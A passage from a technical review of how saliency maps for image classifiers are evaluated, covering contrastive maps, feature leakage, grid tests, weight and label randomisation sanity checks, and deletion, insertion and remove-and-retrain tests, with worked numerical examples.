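Suppose a network has only two classes and scores a photograph 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky", so the probability of "wolf" is 0.731. The formula then reduces to 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 times the difference between the two gradients. Here are invented gradients for three pixels:

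| Pixel | Gradient of the wolf score | Gradient of the husky score | Gradient of the wolf probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 5 | −0.20 |
| Snow | 2 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Corner | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the score map for "wolf", the corner ranks first, the fur second and the snow last. In the probability map, the snow ranks first, the corner has a value of zero and the fur has a negative value, which makes it evidence against "wolf". Raising the fur pixel by 0.1 increases the score for "wolf" to 2.4, but its probability falls from 73.1% to 71.1% because the other class's score rises more, to 1.5.

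The same algebra holds for Grad-CAM before it clips negative values. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the classes' score maps.

Probability maps fade when the network is nearly certain, because the factor that scales them becomes tiny, about 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, therefore suggest using scores for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse, with Grad-CAM-style methods doing better on probabilities and path methods on scores. It is still unclear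 which choice performs better for each kind of method.

A probability gradient can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a very fine ripple to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its slope greatly. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 has slopes of 10 if it oscillates fast enough.

### Maps that subtract the alternatives

A contrastive map can avoid the fading by dropping the factor in front. Wang and Wang proposed this in 2022 as "weighted contrast", which subtracts from the map $\phi^t$ of the target class a weighted average of the other classes' maps:

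$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t} e^{z_k}}$$

If an image scores 2 for wolf, 1 for husky and 0 for cat, the adjusted wolf map is the original wolf map minus 0.73 times the husky map and 0.27 times the cat map. When the maps are gradients of the class scores, the adjusted map equals the gradient of the target class's probability, $p_t$, divided by $p_t(1-p_t)$.

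Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments. They trained a VGG-16 network on photographs of 200 bird species and chose photographs for which the network gave its second-ranked species a probability above 10%. They then kept the regions that a map marked as positive for one species and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the second-ranked species had on average 28.8% of the probability that the top two shared. Keeping the regions marked by its ordinary Grad-CAM map raised this to 46.1%, and keeping those marked by its contrastive map raised it to 75.9%. The ordinary maps for the two species looked much alike, while the contrastive ones were almost complementary.

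That is a large difference, but the measure favours contrastive maps because the share between the top two species is close to what those maps explain. The experiment confirms that subtracting the alternatives isolates what affects the choice between species, but it does not show that contrastive maps are better for other purposes, such as finding everything that a species' score depends on.

Williamson and colleagues propose a different subtraction. Their method, CASE, takes the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients at the last convolutional layer into $\bar\gamma$, and removes from the target's gradient $\gamma_u$ the part that points the same way:

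$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

CASE produced less overlap between classes than the older methods, and removing its top pixels lowered the network's confidence by a competitive amount. But its subtraction is not the same as subtracting one class's score from the other's. Suppose the fur and snow gradients from the table belonged to two channels of that layer. CASE would turn the wolf's (4, 2) into (0, 2), which erases the fur, whereas the true difference is (−1, 2), which treats the fur as evidence against the wolf. With the corner included, CASE gives (−0.8, 2, 0.4), so it keeps part of a function added to both scores. A method could therefore achieve low overlap without finding what separates the classes.

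Contrastive methods also work on transformers. Eriksson and colleagues applied weighted contrast to a vision transformer through Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention rollout. *Contrast-CAT* (2025), which explains transformers that classify text, subtracts the internal activity produced by reference texts. Its maps were best when the references came from other classes and worst when they came from the same class. Some work still uses plain attention rollout, whose maps are not specific to a class. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, use it alongside the gradient-weighted version on bird photographs, and argue that its maps remain informative because each photograph has one labelled bird. That is a reasonable argument for using the maps to check whether a network attends to the bird, but not for using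 them to explain why it chose one of 200 species.

### DiffROAR and feature leakage

Even the right output does not guarantee that the largest gradients lie on the pixels that distinguish the classes. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a procedure called DiffROAR. They train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient. They make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%, with the remaining pixels set to zero. Then they train a new network on each copy and compare accuracies on test images treated in the same way:

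$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A positive value means that the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class, and a random ranking gives zero on average.

For ordinary networks the results were poor. A small fully connected network had positive values on photographs of house numbers, but a similar one did no better than random on pictures of clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the value was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. Gradients of the loss also gave negative values on both datasets when $k$ was below 30%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so its gradient already contrasts that class with the others, and this contrast was not enough to fix the problem.

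Adversarially trained networks did much better. They learn to resist small, misleading changes to images by training on images altered in this way. Their DiffROAR values were positive on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 with $k$ at 20%, ordinary versions of three other networks scored roughly −5%, 2% and 1%, while adversarially trained versions scored about 15%.

DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, which nobody can check on real photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a fixed pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be in either position. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern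 changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this effect, in which the map of one image marks places where the evidence sits in other images, feature leakage. When they always put the digit in the top block, ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only that block. They also prove a version of the result for an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Such a network can separate the classes by the widest possible margin with a gradient that is equally large in every block where the signal can appear and zero in the others.

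The leaked gradient is still a correct derivative, because drawing a faint digit in the empty block would change the score. But the map will mislead a reader who uses it to judge which block the network used.

Adversarial training is a doubtful remedy for someone who needs to explain an existing network, because it produces a different network. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), it made gradient maps on CIFAR-10 concentrate on fewer pixels but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 90.9% to 80.5%. The maps also became somewhat less stable relative to changes in the network's output.

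### The grid test

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced a test that works with real photographs and requires no hand-drawn outlines. It tiles $n \times n$ images of different classes into one picture and asks for a map of each class in turn. The score for a class is the share of positive attribution that falls on its own tile:

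$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive attribution on tile } i}{\text{positive attribution on all tiles}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads attribution evenly scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 on a 2 × 2 grid. A map that highlights every object regardless of class also scores poorly, so the grid is a better test of class evidence than an image with a single object.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) ran this test on two ImageNet networks, using images that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence when shown individually. Pixel-level gradient-based maps had positive values outside the right tile almost as often as inside it. RISE also did poorly, because its random masks share credit between neighbouring tiles. Grad-CAM did well, but it explains only the last stage of the network. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did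 about as well when applied at that same stage. Pixel-level Integrated Gradients maps also outperformed Grad-CAM when heavily blurred, though the blurred maps show little about where in a tile the evidence lies.

A faithful map can still score low. In one grid, Rao and colleagues placed two breeds of dog in opposite corners, and the features of one dog affected the network's class score for the other breed. A map for that other breed would be correct to mark both dogs. Their stricter version, DiFull, runs each tile through the network separately, so a tile's class score cannot depend on any other tile, and any credit given to another tile must be wrong. With the same class in two opposite corners, Grad-CAM marked both, because it averages gradients over the whole grid. Backpropagation-based methods, including guided backpropagation, scored almost perfectly, but this was almost guaranteed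 because the gradient of a class score with respect to a disconnected tile is zero. DiFull can therefore expose some false attributions, but it cannot check which pixels within the right tile matter.

A tiled picture is also an unusual input, with straight seams and several unrelated subjects. A network that classifies a photograph with 99% confidence on its own may process it differently beside three others. BlockMNIST avoids this problem because its networks were trained on two-block images. The grid test also tends to use easy contrasts, since random tiles are more likely to pair a wolf with a school bus than with a husky. *DCBM* (2024) extends the test to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and checks whether maps of visual concepts highlight the right tile. This version has the same limits.

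### Why overlap with an object box is a poor test

Rao and colleagues note that networks use context, and when they do, scores based on hand-drawn boxes penalise a faithful map. Suppose a classifier takes 80% of its evidence for "wolf" from the snow and 20% from the animal. A faithful map would put only 20% of its attribution inside the box around the animal, while a program that finds animals and colours them in, without using the classifier, would score 100%.

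Scoring a map against a box also ignores the alternative classes. The correct box is the same for "wolf" and "husky", so identical maps for the two classes can both score perfectly. Finer annotations help only partly. Kibria and Lafond measure how strongly maps emphasise marked parts of a bird, such as the beak and wings. This is closer to how people tell species apart, but a network may use something else. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues accept that annotations are only a proxy for attribution, and the same is true of a radiologist's outline on a scan.

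## Tests that randomise the model or its labels

Changing the classifier would help detect a program that merely colours in animals, because the program's maps would stay the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests. One replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels.

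### Random weights

For the first test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for a trained network, gave the layer that produces the class scores new random weights, and computed the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and so on until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained. If a map looks the same after all the trained weights have been replaced, it cannot show what the network learned.

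"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested three networks. The largest, Inception v3, was trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps. The other two, a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The paper compared the maps by eye and with four measures, each of which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Two are rank correlations, one computed with the signs of the values and one without. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth correlates summaries of the directions of edges in the two maps.

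Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed on every network. Their maps showed no change no matter how many layers were randomised.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several steps of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random when signs were included. This difference arises because both methods multiply by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, while the digit's pixels get positive or negative values. The maps from before and after randomisation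 therefore look alike when signs are ignored, since both rank the digit above the background, but they differ in which strokes count for or against the class.

Grad-CAM's result also depended on the measure. On Inception v3, its structural similarity stayed high, close to that of the two methods that failed.

### Shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained each of the small networks until its answers matched the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images. A network could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If, for example, a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses has the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps explain nothing about how a scan relates to the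 correct diagnosis.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but for a handwritten 0 they still gave positive values to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, so the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations, even though the network was trained on random labels.

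### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses neither a classifier nor training data, so it would fail both tests. Yet its outputs for three photographs closely resemble some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The edge detector's outputs also look plausible, because most people expect the evidence to be along an object's outline. Feature visualisations need a similar check, because they too can look convincing without reflecting how a network processes photographs.

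Even an untrained convolutional network can produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues work this out for a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter $w$ everywhere, sets negative responses to zero with a ReLU and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient of its output $\ell$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} a_{i+m,\,j+n}\,w_{mn}$$

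where $a$ is 1 where the ReLU lets the response through and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area this pattern of ones and zeros is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the pattern differs, and the edge shows up in the map. The filter can be random, so an outline in a map is no evidence of anything the network learned.

They also tested gradient times input with random numbers in place of the gradient. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially for images that are mostly black.

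### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that guided backpropagation approximately reconstructs the image in a simple random network. The network applies filters $w_i$ to small patches $y_j$ of the image, passes the responses through a ReLU and combines them into class scores:

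$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i,j} V_{ij,k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

All the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. Guided backpropagation keeps a filter only if it responded to the patch and its weight $V_{ij,k}$ for the class is positive. At patch $j$ it therefore adds up

$$\sum_i [V_{ij,k}]^+\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y_j > 0]\;w_i$$

A random filter responds to a patch only if it points partly in the patch's direction. The other parts of the filters cancel when we average over many of them, and the average term is

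$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$$

This is a rescaled copy of the patch. It doesn't depend on the class $k$, so the map is nearly the same for every class. The plain gradient keeps the sign of $V_{ij,k}$. Positive and negative weights are equally common, so they average to zero and only noise remains.

The reconstruction works because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that a network needs at most about a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, to get within 0.1 of the average. In a fully connected network, each filter covers the whole image, and a random network of this type with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture of a cat than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

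Training changes guided backpropagation maps, but not in a way that helps explain the network's choice of class. In a random VGG-16 network, the map reproduced every fine detail of the cat photograph, while in the trained network much of the background disappeared. Nie and colleagues traced this to the trained convolutional layers, which filter out patches without suitable edges or patterns. Randomising only the fully connected layers above them, which combine these patterns into class scores, left the map almost unchanged. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map greatly but hardly affected the guided backpropagation map.

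### Why some forms of LRP ignore the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same insensitivity to later layers in several other methods with modified backward passes. One was layer-wise relevance propagation with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries:

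$$r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_n$$

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. The last layers can then change only the map's overall scale, and rescaling the map for display removes that change.

Suppose each layer has two units and the same matrix:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

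In this example, all the relevance starts on the first unit for "wolf", (1, 0), and on the second for "husky", (0, 1). After one layer these become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). After three they are (0.444, 0.556) and (0.417, 0.583), and after ten they agree to about five decimal places. Every layer mixes the two units, and without negative numbers no later layer can restore the difference.

In real networks the matrices differ and convolutions slow the mixing, but convergence can still be almost complete. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. Convergence also occurred with the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Much larger values prevented it but gave noisy maps.

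DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward pass that did not converge. It compares a network's activity on an image with its activity on a reference image, and it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, because its extra ReLU means the backward pass is no longer a fixed product of matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a single theory for both guided backpropagation and LRP that requires milder assumptions.

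### Criticisms of the weight test

Later researchers mostly accepted the idea behind the tests but disputed how to carry out the first one. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) summarises several earlier objections. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some methods fail because of the task, not because they ignore the weights. For example, if every picture shows one object on a plain background, a random network also responds mainly to the object, since nothing else in the picture varies. A faithful map would then highlight the object both before and after randomisation.

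Binder and colleagues add an objection to structural similarity. The measure multiplies a comparison of average values by a second factor. For patches of two maps $A$ and $B$, this factor is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C}$$

where cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero, so the factor and the whole measure are close to zero. The test treats low similarity as success, so a map of pure noise gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so part of their good result may come from the noise and not from any dependence on what the network learned.

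Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. The lower layers keep their trained weights until the last steps, and the units that respond strongly there tend to have the most influence on the layers above. If a higher unit receives activations of 5 and 1 through new random weights, and the stronger input's contribution is positive, the weaker input's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 6% of the time. Regions that strongly activated the lower layers will therefore usually still affect the randomised network's output, and a faithful map should still highlight them. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the lake can't affect the scores, whatever the weights above are.

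Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network had barely changed either.

These objections help to explain why two tests gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than gradients in the randomisation test, but clearly better when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions and measured the fall in the class probability. Guided backpropagation may still ignore the class, though. If a network recognises an animal by its body, blurring the parts with the strongest outlines will lower the probability, and a map can highlight those parts without any information about the class. Binder and colleagues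 recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

### A smoothed test and a faster one

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two revised tests in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The smoothed test averages each method's maps over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before and after randomisation, and compares the two averages. Fifty copies were usually enough. Smoothing considerably raised the similarity scores of gradient methods, meaning they did worse, but hardly changed those of guided backpropagation and LRP. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, then noise accounted for only a small part of the difference between methods.

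Their efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of the values that fall in bin $b$. The score is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map $e$ to the fully randomised network's map $\hat e$:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A positive score means that randomisation made the map more complex. Calculating the score requires only two maps and no choice of which layer to randomise first. However, entropy does not depend on where the values lie in the map. If randomisation moved every highlight from the dog to the sky but kept the same mix of bright and dark pixels, the score would be zero.

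The efficient test ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. It gave purely random maps lower scores than the original test did, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored even lower than the random maps. Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the tests were, with 1 as the ideal. Across their settings, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smoothed one between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient one between 0.55 and 0.74. The gains are modest, and not all are statistically significant. Every attribution method they tried produced maps that changed at least somewhat with the weights, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

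### How researchers ran the test in 2026

Some applied studies still use a single measure. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained a network to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves. They ran the top-down test on 40 pictures of apple leaves, using only rank correlation. The correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad when only the final layer was random, and 0.18 and 0.26 when the whole network was random. They conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that much of its map reflects low-level structure in the image.

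That is a reasonable warning, but the gap depends on how much of the network has been randomised. It is large while the lower layers are still trained and small once the whole network is random. Binder and colleagues would expect a faithful map to keep some of its structure while the lower layers are still trained. The SmoothGrad maps also used absolute values. The photographs show leaves in similar positions on uniform backgrounds, so the task itself could keep the correlations high.

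Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, used several measures on a small vision transformer for medical images. The model scores each patch of the image for each class and averages these scores, so it provides a map of its own. Maps of 28 images before and after full randomisation compared as follows:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
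| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| The model's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Gradient-weighted rollout and RISE fail completely when judged by cosine similarity but pass when judged by overlap, which is close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The results differ because cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and nearly equal. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) rank their patches in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Angelakis rightly warns against relying on cosine similarity alone, but also describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on every measure. The table doesn't support this, since higher rank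 correlation or overlap means less sensitivity, and only plain attention rollout scores higher on either.

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward calculations, as well as the maps, before and after randomisation. It treats a backward pass as a set of paths from the class score to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures how far the probabilities change. On a vision transformer, this distance rose to around the level of a fully random network as randomisation proceeded. Yet the map from LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original under full randomisation, the highest of any method tested. Much of the change in the calculation was lost when the paths were added up into a map. This is still a problem for someone who uses LRP to explain a classification, because they see only the map.

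### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

Binder and colleagues agree with Adebayo and colleagues that an explanation of what a network learned must change when the network's behaviour changes. Failing a randomisation test is therefore a serious fault, provided the randomisation changed what the network responds to. A map that fails can still help locate an object, but it can't support a claim about why the network chose one class over another.

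Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because neither randomisation test measures how much a highlighted pixel affects the trained network's class score. A program that used the network's weights to generate random numbers would pass, because new weights would give new numbers. Reversing every sign in a gradient map would turn evidence for a class into evidence against it, but the similarity scores would stay the same because both maps in each comparison would be reversed. Grad-CAM passed the original tests, although its averaging can highlight a cell that lowered the class score. Saliency maps for chest radiographs have also passed the weight test but did not help people predict the classifier's errors.

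## Tests that remove or restore pixels

Removal tests measure how much the highlighted pixels affect the trained network's output, which randomisation tests do not. Researchers cover the regions that a saliency map ranks highest, run the network again and record how far its output falls.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard tests in the paper that presented RISE. The deletion test sets the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, records the probability of the predicted class, and continues down the ranking until no original pixels remain. The deletion curve plots this probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in the same order. In this test, a good ranking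 gives a large area under the curve.

Suppose we cut a photograph of a wolf into four equal patches and remove them in the order that a map gives. The probability of "wolf" is 0.9 for the whole photograph and then 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The trapezoid rule multiplies the average height of each step by its width, 1/4:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9+0.5}{2}+\frac{0.5+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}+\frac{0.1+0.1}{2}\right) = 0.325$$

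A second map orders the same patches differently, which gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The area under its curve is 0.55, so the first map does better.

The area depends only on how the map orders the patches. A map with the values 100, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same area as one with 4, 3, 2 and 1, so a small area is no evidence that the values themselves are right. It also doesn't show that the map helps people predict the network's output, which has to be tested in experiments with people. Several recent methods optimise these areas directly, including those in Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), *Learn to Rank*, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026).

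If both tests replaced missing pixels in the same way, insertion would produce the same pictures as removing the lowest-ranked patches first, but in reverse order. In an image of four patches, for example, inserting only the top patch gives the same picture as removing the other three. A large area under the insertion curve therefore means that removing the lowest-ranked patches first does not lower the class score much.

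On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, Petsiuk and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.108 for RISE, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. The insertion areas were 0.727, 0.677 and 0.662 respectively. RISE scored best on both tests, with the lowest deletion area and the highest insertion area, but some of its lead may be because its random masking resembles the deletion test.

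### How the replacement pixels affect the score

A convolutional network needs a value at every input position, so a test that removes pixels must replace them with something, and the network responds to the replacement too. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored to a plain canvas, which a network may classify as a balloon. For this reason, they start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings.

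In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they blacked out. This happened even when they removed the least important patches. Across ImageNet, blacking out a random half of each image pushed the predictions towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

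A fall in the score may therefore come from the black squares rather than the loss of what they cover. Jain and colleagues tested whether removal could still distinguish good maps from bad ones. They took LIME explanations of the ResNet-50, explanations of a second ResNet-50 trained from another random start, explanations of a vision transformer, and random explanations. Removing the regions that each explanation ranked highest changed the first ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate in all four cases, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

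Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the ranking of attribution methods in the deletion test depended heavily on the baseline, the image or values that stand for missing information. They tested more than 15 methods and 11 baselines, including black, the mean colour, noise and shuffled pixels.

This happens even in a linear classifier. Take the four-pixel image from the start of the report, with pixel values of 56, 231, 24 and 2 and weights for "dog" of 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0. Setting each pixel to black in turn lowers the score by 84, 300.3, 50.4 and 0, so the best order starts with the second pixel, which gradient times input ranks first. If the test instead darkens each pixel by 10, the score falls by 15, 13, 21 and 0, so the best order starts with the third pixel, which the plain gradient ranks first. Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for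 all linear models. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion score with a black baseline, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it with added uniform noise.

Insertion rankings varied much less with the baseline, but Picard and colleagues traced this to a weakness in the test. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the network had trained on. Whatever the baseline, maps did well if they quickly restored a picture that the network could process normally. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from images close to the training data. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion, and adds that sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore more secondary evidence.

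The missing part of an image can be replaced with something realistic. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between treating a feature as absent by replacing it with a reference value and by averaging over what could plausibly be there given the visible rest. The second method keeps the image realistic, but it can fail to remove the evidence. Picard and colleagues show this failure with a husky that a network recognises by the snow. The deletion test removes the snow first, and an image generator fills the gap with more snow.

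Researchers found a trade-off among existing baselines, since those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Their own baseline is a synthetic image, optimised so that the inputs to the network's last layer are all close to zero. It improved the trade-off in their tests, but it differs from network to network, and a better trade-off does not by itself show that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

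### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the fall in accuracy after pixels are removed comes from the images being unfamiliar to the network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information about the class, but the first network had not been trained to use it.

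In ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), a test by Hooker and colleagues, an attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The test replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. Lower accuracy suggests that the method found the informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. They added a random ranking and an edge filter as controls, neither of which uses the network.

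These are the accuracies on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Ranking | Accuracy of the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| Squared SmoothGrad, on gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.4% |

The three basic methods did worse than random guessing. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did far better than either control. Squared SmoothGrad squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the size of this gain. They noticed that both variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

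Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give evidence that the result of a remove-and-retrain test depends partly on the shape of the removed area. They randomly removed 90% of each image in a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The retrained network's accuracy was 62.0% when the removed pixels were scattered and 5.3% when they formed one rectangle. Neither way of choosing pixels used the network, so the difference can't reflect faithfulness to it. Scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than a large rectangle is.

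They then blurred the maps from ordinary attribution methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so for a given image it cannot add information about the network. If $Z$ stands for the network and the attribution method, $A$ for the map, $\tilde A$ for the blurred map and $X$ for the image, then

$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A better ROAR score is therefore not enough to show that a map reveals more about the network.

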